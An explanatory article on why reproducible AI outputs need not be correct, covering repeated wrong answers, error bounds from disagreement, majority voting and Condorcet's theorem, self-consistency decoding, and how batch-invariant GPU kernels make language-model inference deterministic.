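# Does reproducible AI behaviour guarantee correctness? How flawed data and wrong objectives persist across repeated runs

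## What "reproducible" and "correct" mean for an AI system

An AI system is reproducible if it gives the same result when someone runs it again. It is correct if that result is right by the standard its user cares about. A reproducible system can give the same wrong answer every time. People easily confuse the two properties, since a person who answers a question the same way every time usually seems to know the answer.

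In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, independent researcher Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without further instructions, the model got this right in none of 20 runs. A hundred runs would probably have produced close to a hundred wrong answers, although 20 failures in a row cannot exclude a success rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence).

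### How a model learns and how it answers

A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers start with random weights and run the model on training data, the examples from which it learns. In many tasks each example carries a label, the answer that a person or another model attached to it, such as "dog" for a photograph. A formula called the objective scores the model's output, for instance by its distance from the label, and the training program repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. The program has access only to the data and the objective. If somebody labelled a thousand wolves as dogs, the answer "dog" earns a better score on those wolves, and training pushes the model towards it just as it would towards a true label.

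A language model's basic objective is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then train it further on selected examples and ratings. After that the weights usually stay fixed, and a user's correction does not change them. Danilevsky explains in an IBM article that a single correction would compete with many millions of other pieces of data, and that changing the model requires another training cycle.

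A language model writes an answer one word at a time. It assigns a score to every word that could come next, and the program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If word i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all candidate words j. Suppose the only candidates after the car wash question are "walk", with a score of 2, and "drive", with a score of 1. The program picks "walk" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At zero, which by convention means always taking the most likely word, it picks "walk" on every run, so the answer is consistent but always wrong.

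The randomness comes from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking choices, so the same seed gives the same choices. With the temperature at zero, or with a fixed seed, the output should be deterministic, meaning that the inputs and settings fully determine it. Small rounding differences between machines can still change the output, and engineers have to remove those separately.

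### Levels of reproducibility

"Run again" covers several different exercises, and a claim that a system is reproducible means little until it specifies what stayed the same.

1. A user reruns a deployed model on the same input. The weights do not change, so any variation comes from the sampling of words or from the machinery.
2. A developer retrains the model with the same data, code and seed. If nothing else interferes, the new weights match the old ones.
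3. A developer retrains it on the same data with a new seed, which changes the random starting weights and often the order of the examples. This can matter enormously. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite an experiment in which Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, 16 times with identical settings and different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%.
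4. Another team rebuilds the system from its written description, with code of its own. One researcher attempted this for 255 papers, again according to Desai and colleagues, and succeeded for 63.5% of them.
5. Another team repeats the whole study on new data.

Some errors survive further down this list than others. Labelling errors in a training set persist through any number of reruns and through retraining with any seed. A bug in the code may disappear when a second team writes its own version. A flaw in the original data remains until the data is replaced, and even then it can return if the new labels come from the same faulty process.

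Authors disagree about what counts as reproducibility. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) calls an experiment reproducible when outside researchers repeat it using whatever text, code or data the original team shared and reach the same conclusions. He calls it repeatability when the same investigators rerun their own experiment, and he sees little value in an outsider merely rerunning it on the same hardware. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) instead defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each collected their own data.

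Other communities use the two words the opposite way round. The National Academies pointed out that the definitions adopted in 2016 by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer science, contradicted usage in most neighbouring fields. The ACM now uses "reproducibility" for a different team with the same experimental set-up and "replicability" for a different team with a different set-up, according to *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026). *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers and identifies eight separate concerns that go by that word, including label quality. The plain sense, getting the same result when something is run again, covers all five exercises above, provided each use makes clear what stayed fixed.

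Reproducibility also depends on what counts as the same result. In an essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, Gundersen describes three degrees of reproduction, using the example of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. In the first, a rerun gives every picture the same class as before. In the second, some pictures get a different class, but the same statistical test still favours the same algorithm. In the third, researchers use a different test and still reach the original conclusion.

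The same issue arises with language models, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) therefore compares meanings. It takes the model's most likely answer, samples 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and classes a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 mean the same thing.

### Reliability, validity and the marking of answers

Psychologists and statisticians drew a similar distinction long before language models existed. A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A set of scales that always shows 500 grams too much is reliable but not valid. Weighing the same bag of flour on it fifty times gives fifty matching readings, and the error shows up only when someone puts a known weight on the scales. The National Academies illustrate this with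 arrows on a target. A tight cluster in the outer ring is precise but inaccurate, and a viewer who cannot see the bull's eye cannot assume that the tighter of two clusters is closer to it.

An AI system's output can be judged correct against at least three standards. Researchers most often use an answer key, a set of reference answers or tests that a program uses to mark the output. Answer keys contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) audited repeated answers to GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. A minority of the questions looked ambiguous or mislabelled, and one of them drew a consistent answer that contradicted the key. Marking can fail even when the key is sound. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps. On hard questions, a text-matching program marked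 many of their consistent answers wrong, but about 30% of those were right and differed from the key only in form.

Success on the stated objective is a separate standard from factual accuracy. Human writing contains many popular misconceptions. A model trained to predict text does well on its objective when it repeats a misconception that is the likely continuation of a passage, even though a reader who wanted the facts gets a wrong answer.

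That reader is judging whether the output serves the purpose someone wanted it for, which is the standard that matters most in use and is hardest to score. In a medical case described by Desai and colleagues, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia in images and reached an AUC of up to 0.931 on test images from the hospital systems that had supplied the training data. (An AUC of 0.931 means that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it about 93% of the time.) At other hospitals, performance fell markedly. The models had picked up features of the hospital, which they could identify with more than 99.95% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Agreement with the original answer key would have stayed high on every rerun, but a doctor at a new hospital needed a model that could detect pneumonia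 in patients there.

Even on the car wash question, an answer can meet one standard and not another. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a program searched each answer for a recommendation to drive and, separately, for any mention that the car must be at the car wash. Under one long set of instructions, 6 of 20 answers recommended driving, and only 2 of those also mentioned the reason. All six would help someone who just wants to know what to do, but only those two would help someone who means to rely on the model's reasoning for the next question.

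### The four combinations

An AI system can be reproducible, correct, both or neither. In the follow-up study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both when given only a short set of instructions called STAR (situation, task, action, result). It correctly recommended driving in 100 of 100 runs. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in products, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs.

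In programming, answers can vary and still be right. In Steven Sklar's *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), an engineer recounts how he stopped worrying that a model writes different code each time he asks. He argues that the result has to be exact, but there are endless ways to write a program that produces it.

Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 research hypotheses and asked ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. The answers varied and were often wrong. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports accuracy of 76.5% in 2024 and 80% in 2025. In SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times the answers kept changing*, Cicek recalls several hypotheses that ChatGPT called true five times and false five times. The two accounts disagree about what a figure of 73% measures. The university describes it as the share of statements that ChatGPT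 judged accurately every time, while SciTechDaily describes it as the share on which the answers were consistent, which would include any that were consistently wrong.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproducible** | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the STAR instructions alone, recommends driving to the car wash in 100 of 100 runs. | In Jo's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no instructions fails the same question in 20 of 20 runs. |
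| **Not reproducible** | A model asked for a sorting program writes different code on each run, and every version sorts properly. | ChatGPT labels one hypothesis true in five runs and false in five, so at least half of its answers are wrong. |

Whether the code in the lower left cell counts as reproducible depends on what one compares. Its wording changes from run to run, but its behaviour is as reproducible as the answer above it.

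### One strong claim and two weaker ones

Reproducibility does not guarantee correctness, because a system can give the same wrong answer on every run. Few specialists argue otherwise. The National Academies write, "Exact reproducibility does not guarantee the correctness of the computation," and give the example of an undetected error in code that produces the same faulty result each time someone applies it. Raff and colleagues likewise mention results that other teams can reproduce but that are meaningless because the experiment was badly set up.

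People mostly dispute two weaker claims. The first is that reproducibility is evidence of correctness, so a stable answer deserves more trust than an unstable one. If a question has one right answer, disagreement between runs does prove that some of them are wrong. For example, when ten runs split evenly between two answers, at least five must be wrong. But ten runs that agree may all be right or all be wrong.

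How often consistent answers are right depends on the questions. Across the 8,000 runs in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, all four models were more often correct on questions where they behaved consistently, but the pattern reversed on questions that the models as a group mostly failed. On those questions, the scoring program marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong, and removing the roughly 30% that it had mis-scored still leaves more than half of the 61 in error. A user who cannot tell whether a question is hard for the model therefore cannot tell how far to trust a consistent answer. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, a smaller proportion of consistent answers were wrong. Two of its systems, JEV and Astra, each repeated the same label on 28 of 30 items, and five of those labels were wrong for JEV and six for Astra. Many errors also persist when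 the question is reworded, which is a stiffer test than repeating it. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 77.7% of the consistent wrong answers stayed identical across three variants of the question.

The other weaker claim, that reproducibility is a precondition for checking correctness, has good cases behind it. The National Academies concede that rerunning faulty code repeats the fault, but add that researchers who share their code give others a chance to find it. This happened with a 2017 study that claimed to identify suicidal thinking from brain scans with 91% accuracy. The study's code and part of its data were public. Rerunning the code would only have returned the same 91%, but by reading it Verstynen and Kording (2023) found that information from the test cases had leaked into the design of the classifier. The paper was eventually retracted, as Desai and colleagues relate.

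However, people can check many outputs without rerunning the system. A programmer can test code that no model will ever write the same way again, and a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone arrived at it. The precondition claim is too strong for such outputs. It is more plausible when someone wants to know why a system went wrong, because an engineer who can reproduce a failure can change the data, the objective or the code one at a time and see which change removes it.

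## Theory: which errors repetition can reveal

A program that always returns 5 for 2 + 2 is reproducible but wrong. Determinism only requires a system to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, and that output can be anything. *"Determinism" is the Biggest Cope in AI Adoption*, a blog post about companies that reject language models for being unpredictable, also argues that ordinary software can be reproducible without being correct.

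### What disagreement proves

When runs disagree, some of them must be wrong, and the extent of the disagreement sets a minimum on the error rate. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, a model answers it many times, and the most common answer appears in a share m of the runs. The right answer cannot appear more often than the most common one, so the error rate is at least 1 − m. If ten runs give answer A six times, B three times and C once, at least four are wrong. Seven are wrong if B is right, nine if C is right, and all ten if the right answer never came up. When all ten runs agree, m is 1 and the minimum is zero, so the bound does not rule out any error rate.

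Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove a similar bound for computer programs. The researchers compare what the programs output when given the same input, not their wording. Let e be the probability that a generated program gives a wrong output, and d the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs. Whenever two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and the chance that at least one of two programs is wrong cannot exceed 2e. So d is at most 2e, and half the disagreement rate is a lower bound on the error rate. (Counting the commonest answer gives a bound at least as strong. With the shares above, two random draws differ 54% of the time, which puts the error rate at 27% or more, while 1 − m puts it at 40% or more.)

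They tested this on 16 language models and two standard sets of programming problems. Disagreement flagged about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors and none of the tasks without errors. Generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points.

Both bounds hold only if the question has one right answer. If someone asks for a prime number above 100, ten different replies may all be right.

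The same logic extends to sets of related questions, including questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies it to chess positions and forecasts. For example, if a model gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2028 and a 30% chance by 2030, at least one figure must be wrong. Such a check can reveal errors even in a fully deterministic model, because it changes the question instead of repeating it.

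Agreement is less informative than disagreement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that two experts who agree completely on a test could have any mark from zero to full. In one example, a classifier sorts ten items into two classes, a and b. Before anyone sees its answers, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items truly belong to class a and how many of each class the classifier got right. Once an observer learns that it labelled four items a and six items b, 35 combinations remain, including a perfect score and a score of zero. If a second classifier gave the same ten labels, all 35 would still be possible.

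### Bias, variance and noise

When answers are numbers, statisticians can separate the part of the error that repetition exposes from the part that it hides. The standard formula comes from Geman and colleagues (1992), and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, review it. It applies to squared error, the square of the distance between the estimate and the outcome:

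expected error = bias squared + variance + noise

Suppose a model estimates how long a taxi will take from a station to an airport. Its estimate on one run is f, and its average estimate over all possible runs is f̄. An actual trip takes time y, and the average time for such trips is y*.

- The bias is f̄ − y*, the distance between the model's average estimate and the best possible estimate.
- The variance is the average of (f − f̄)², which measures how widely single estimates scatter around the model's own average.
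- The noise is the average of (y − y*)², which measures how much the trips themselves vary. No model can remove it by making better use of the same inputs.

The formula comes from writing f − y as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − y*) + (y* − y) and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because deviations from an average cancel out and the model's scatter is independent of the traffic.

Suppose trips average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, while the model's estimates average 36 minutes with a standard deviation of 4. The bias squared is 36, the variance is 16 and the noise is 9, which gives an expected squared error of 61. If a user averages k independent runs, the variance falls to 16/k, so the expected squared error is 49 with four runs and 46 with sixteen. It never falls below 45, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias or the noise. Someone who sees only the estimates will see their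 average get closer to 36 minutes as the number of runs grows.

Averaging removes all of the variance only if the runs' errors are independent. If each run has variance σ² and any two runs have correlation ρ, the average of n runs has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). As n grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this result to groups of AI agents. With a correlation of 0.25, a quarter of the taxi model's variance would remain however many runs were averaged.

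Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what changes between runs. Textbooks usually describe retraining the model on fresh data each time, and Wood and colleagues note that the random starting weights can also be varied. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead hold one trained model fixed and vary its examples and sampling. For example, suppose a developer retrains the taxi model with many different seeds, and the copies' predictions average 32 minutes. Four of the original model's six minutes of bias then came from an unlucky seed. Those four minutes are bias when only the original model is rerun, so averaging its runs won't remove them, but they are variance across the retrained copies, and averaging the copies will remove them.

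### A worked example with right and wrong answers

Most questions put to a language model have answers that are either right or wrong, and for these, as Wood and colleagues point out, the three terms no longer simply add up. Random variation can even help. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, with each answer treated as one choice rather than a string of words. On 70 of the questions, it gives the right answer with probability 0.55 and the most likely wrong answer with probability 0.30, and other wrong answers share the remaining 0.15. On the other 30, it gives the right answer with probability 0.30 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.60.

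A single random sample per question scores 0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.475, or 47.5%, on average. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it scores 70% and makes the same 30 errors on every run.

A majority vote, in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer wins, leads to the same result. The table shows approximate scores, assuming that ties are broken at random and that no two of the scattered answers are the same.

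| Samples per question | Right on the 70 questions | Right on the 30 questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 30% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| 25 | 92% | 5% | 66% |
| 100 | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 69.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The overall score rises while performance on the 30 questions falls sharply. *Ensembles of Random Sphere Cover Classifiers* (2014) summarises an analysis by Domingos that explains this. Random variation adds errors where the model's main answer is right and removes some where it is wrong. Compared with always giving the most likely answer, sampling once loses 31.5 points on the 70 questions and gains 9 on the 30, which lowers the score from 70% to 47.5%.

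The degree of agreement would mislead a user here because it is higher where the most common answer is wrong. That answer takes 55% of the samples on the 70 questions where it is right and 60% on the 30 where it is wrong. The lower bound on the error rate of single samples is still valid, but it hides the problem. It is 45% on the 70 questions, which equals the true rate, and 40% on the 30, where the true rate is 70%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested whether the agreement among a few samples, or the model's uncertainty about each word, could identify the hard science questions on which voting would help, and found that neither could.

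Removing the randomness, so that the model always gives its likeliest answer, raises accuracy by 22.5 points but stops reruns from warning the user about errors. All 100 questions then show perfect agreement, and the lower bound drops to zero on each.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result behind the table in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability, so the model's most likely answer wins. Accuracy therefore levels off at the proportion of questions on which that answer is right. In records of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answering 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, although at least one sampled answer was right on 88% of the problems. On many problems, then, the right answer lost the vote, but someone able to recognise it on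 sight could have recovered it.

### Self-consistency decoding

Developers use this kind of vote in self-consistency decoding, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They show the model a few worked solutions so that it writes out its reasoning, then sample up to 40 solutions at a temperature above zero. A program extracts the final answers, discards the reasoning and returns the most common answer. With PaLM-540B, a Google language model, the vote raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

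Voting did no better than always taking the most likely answer in the worked example because that example treats an answer as one choice. A language model instead chooses one word at a time. Wang and colleagues measured the gain from voting against greedy decoding (running the model at temperature zero), which follows a single line of reasoning and can end in an answer that is not the most likely overall. One of their problems describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted only the 20 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct 25, one by subtracting both numbers from 60 and the other by first placing the second stop at mile 45. The vote counts all routes to 25 together, so if there are many, their combined probability can exceed that of 40 even though no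 single route is especially likely.

Voting can therefore correct errors that a model makes on every run at temperature zero, unless the wrong answer also has the highest total probability across all reasoning paths.

The method assumes that sound reasoning converges on one answer while faulty reasoning scatters. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that a right answer given only 20% of the time still wins if all the wrong answers differ. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) considers a set of responses that includes 12 wrong ones. A vote has an expected accuracy of 97.8% if those 12 all give different answers, but 20.5% if they all give the same one, even though the same responses are right in both cases. Newer models may fit the assumption less well, since Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's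 reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to match.

Wang and colleagues also found that GSM8K answers with more votes were more often right, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. The lower bound supports that use, because low agreement guarantees a high error rate among the samples.

### Condorcet's jury argument

Confidence in voting has an older source. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that a large jury deciding by majority will almost certainly be right. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a modern proof. If an odd number n of voters choose between two options, and each independently picks the right one with probability p, the majority is right with probability

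Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. When p is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the jury grows. With p at 0.6, three voters are right 65% of the time and 101 voters 98% of the time. When p is below one half, the same formula works in reverse. With p at 0.4, three voters are right 35% of the time and 101 voters only 2% of the time.

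*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions: two options, equally competent voters, independence, and a better-than-even chance that each voter is right. Independence matters because a copied vote adds no information. If a developer runs a deterministic model 101 times on one input, the outputs are identical and provide no more information than a single vote.

Sampled runs of a single model on the same question are nearly independent. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions with the same model and found that, after accounting for each problem's difficulty, the correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.0007. The assumption that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong is the one that fails. On the 30 bad questions in the worked example, each vote is right with probability 0.30, so adding independent votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With more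 than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, but it still needs more votes than any wrong answer.

Average accuracy hides this failure. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of its questions, but only 10% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 74%, and Condorcet's formula with p = 0.74 would predict that a large jury is almost certain to be right. But the majority's accuracy tends to 80% as the jury grows. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a theorem about cases like this, where a shared factor affects every voter. As long as that factor never pushes the voters below an even chance of being right, the majority still ends up right, though correlation means it takes more voters to get there. In any situation where the factor does push them below an even chance, the majority ends up wrong however many vote.

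Using different models as voters helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine language models that graded other models' outputs. Bay and Yearick cite an average correlation of 0.39 between the nine models' errors. A standard formula from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts that into the equivalent of 2.2 independent voters. The best single model outperformed the panel.

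### Which change exposes which error

Repetition reveals an error only if the cause of the error varies between repetitions. This rule holds for the taxi model, the worked example and the jury. The table applies it to the main causes of error in a trained model, with the taxi model as the example.

| Cause of the error | Change that can expose it | How it might look in the taxi model |
|---|---|---|
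| Sampling noise | Rerun the model with a new sampling seed | Most estimates fall anywhere between 28 and 44 minutes. |
| Random initialisation | Retrain with a new seed | One copy averages 36 minutes, but many copies together average 32. |
| A bug in the code | Have another team write its own code | The program counts the time spent at traffic lights twice. |
| Flawed data | Collect new data in a different way | Drivers started the clock at the booking instead of the pick-up. |
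| A wrong objective | Judge the model by a different measure of success | Training penalised short estimates more than long ones, so the model pads every estimate. |

Each change leaves the causes in the rows below it in place, so only the last change removes the padded estimates. Because the objective rewards padding, the model would score well on it after any number of reruns, or after training on perfect data.

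A change of the right kind can still miss the error, for instance when two teams misread the same specification and write the same bug. When a change produces a different result, it shows only that at least one of the two versions is wrong, and someone still has to find out which.

A passenger with a stopwatch could detect the six extra minutes without any of these changes, but not their cause. Whether the extra minutes count as an error depends on what passengers want. If they mainly want to avoid missing their flights, the padded estimates might serve them better than accurate ones.

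This mathematics does not show how often each kind of error occurs, and the value of agreement depends on that. Suppose that over repeated runs on 100 questions, a model always answers 60 correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to another 10, and varies on the remaining 30. A user who keeps only the unanimous answers has 70, of which 86% are right. If the model instead always answers 10 correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to 60, the user still has 70 unanimous answers, but only 14% are right. The pattern of agreement is identical in both cases, so more reruns would not distinguish them. Researchers have to test real models on questions with known answers and count how many of the unanimous answers are right.

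## Engineering: how identical outputs are produced and what they are good for

A language model often gives different text for the same question even at temperature zero, where the text should be identical every time. This can happen even when the model hasn't changed, because of how computers add numbers and how companies share their machines among users.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, and loses the other two 4s in the same way. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair still rounds to 1000, but the second makes 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits,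 but the effect remains. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He and his colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The order changes because of how servers handle traffic. A server groups requests from many users into batches, since a graphics processor (GPU) works most efficiently when it does many similar calculations together. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use different methods for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers to add. If the batch contains one request, the kernel splits the sum between two parts of the GPU so that neither is idle, and adds the numbers in pairs. If it contains four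 requests, both parts are already in use, so the kernel adds each request's numbers from left to right. On the three-digit machine, the same request would produce 1010 in a small batch and 1000 in a larger one.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, although the GPU works in parallel throughout. This counts against the explanation many engineers used to give for varying outputs, that a GPU's parallel parts finish their work in an unpredictable order. The server is deterministic in the sense that an identical set of requests would get identical answers, but each user controls only one request in the set, so the same request can get different answers when the others change.

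These rounding differences are usually far too small to change which word is most likely, but they matter when two words are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model completing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny change in the arithmetic can put "butter" ahead, and the model then writes a different recipe.

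Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models on several kinds of GPU, batched the same prompt with different sets of other prompts, and compared each word's probability across runs until the texts diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 changed much less. The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this pattern. At a temperature of 1, a small change δ in a word's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but about 0.01δ when p is 0.99.

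One changed word can alter the rest of an answer, because the model generates each word from the words before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then repeated them under ordinary traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, however, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

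### The Thinking Machines demonstration

Horace He and his colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers and ended with Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

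Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference is one of wording. The researchers did not check the answers for accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the 80 versions later disagreed about any facts. The lower bound on the error rate from the previous section doesn't help either, because there are countless accurate ways to describe Feynman. Every answer gave the same date of birth even before the researchers made the outputs reproducible. If the model had learned the wrong date, all 1,000 answers would have repeated it.

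They rewrote the kernels to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. The change was needed in matrix multiplication, a step that rescales the model's internal numbers, and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier words. Attention was the hardest because a long text gives the GPU so much to add that it has to divide the work. In ordinary kernels, the number of pieces depends on the traffic, so a text of 1,000 tokens might be divided into four pieces of 250. The new kernel fixes the size of each piece, so the same text is always divided into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

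This variation can affect whether answers are correct as well as how they are worded. Zhao and colleagues cite tests by Atıl and others on hosted models with supposedly deterministic settings, which found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task results available across repeated runs, so some answers must have changed from right to wrong. Batch-invariant kernels would keep the score the same across runs, but that score could as easily be near the bottom of the range as near the top.

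### What identical outputs cost

Kernels that must add numbers in a fixed order can't switch to the fastest method for each batch. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improving the attention kernel. The improved version still took 61.5% longer than the standard software.

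SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%. However, SGLang's deterministic mode applies to a whole batch, so one request that needs a deterministic answer also slows the others. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and only one needed a deterministic answer, the server's output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

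Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens quickly with ordinary kernels, then checks them. It recalculates a fixed number of recent tokens at a time, always in the same way, and releases only those that match. If one differs, it discards everything after the last match and continues from there. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check. In the same test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

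Zhao and colleagues' system, CORUN, uses the ordinary kernels but keeps the batch size fixed. It processes each user's prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. This works well when the server is busy, but when only one request is active, nearly all the computation goes into dummy entries, and CORUN can be slower than batch-invariant kernels.

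| Method | Who measured it | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang with batch-invariant kernels | Gond and colleagues | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when processing large jobs |
| vLLM with batch-invariant kernels | Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| LLM-42, one request in 11 deterministic | Gond and colleagues | About 2% fewer tokens per second |
| CORUN, all requests deterministic | Zhao and colleagues | 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM with batch-invariant kernels |

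The tests used different models and machines, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The two teams also report conflicting results for LLM-42 when every request has to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their workloads, where it was 6% slower. Zhao and colleagues, who used larger models, found it slower than both CORUN and batch-invariant kernels. With one of those models, 45% of the tokens generated on the fast path had to be discarded.

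All these guarantees have limits. CORUN's guarantee covers only reruns with the same weights, hardware, software and number of GPUs. Dividing a model among a different number of GPUs changes the order of additions, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) addresses. Joshi and colleagues note that a provider can also replace a model while keeping its name. Deterministic kernels cannot reproduce the old model's answers after such a change.

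### The practical case for determinism

Supporters of deterministic models mostly want them for engineering. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists debugging, reinforcement learning and testing larger systems that contain a model as uses. Gond and colleagues add safety audits, and mention bugs that appear only when requests fall into a particular batch.

Intermittent faults are slow to investigate. Suppose a fault appears in 8 of every 1,000 runs, as often as "New York City" did in the Feynman test. An engineer changes the code and then sees 100 clean runs. This is weak evidence of a repair, since it would happen 45% of the time even if the change had done nothing. It takes about 373 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the system is deterministic and has recorded its inputs and settings, one rerun reproduces the fault and a second, after the change, shows whether it is gone for that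 input, though the repair might still fail on others. The engineer can also remove parts of the input one at a time to find out which of them triggers the fault.

Developers use the same property in regression tests. They store a set of inputs and outputs, rerun the inputs after each software update, and investigate anything that changes. With a deterministic system, any change must come from the update. But the test only compares new outputs with old ones, and the old ones may be wrong. If a developer stored "walk" as the answer to the car wash question, an update that made the model recommend driving would fail the test, even though the new answer is right. Someone therefore has to check that the stored answers are correct.

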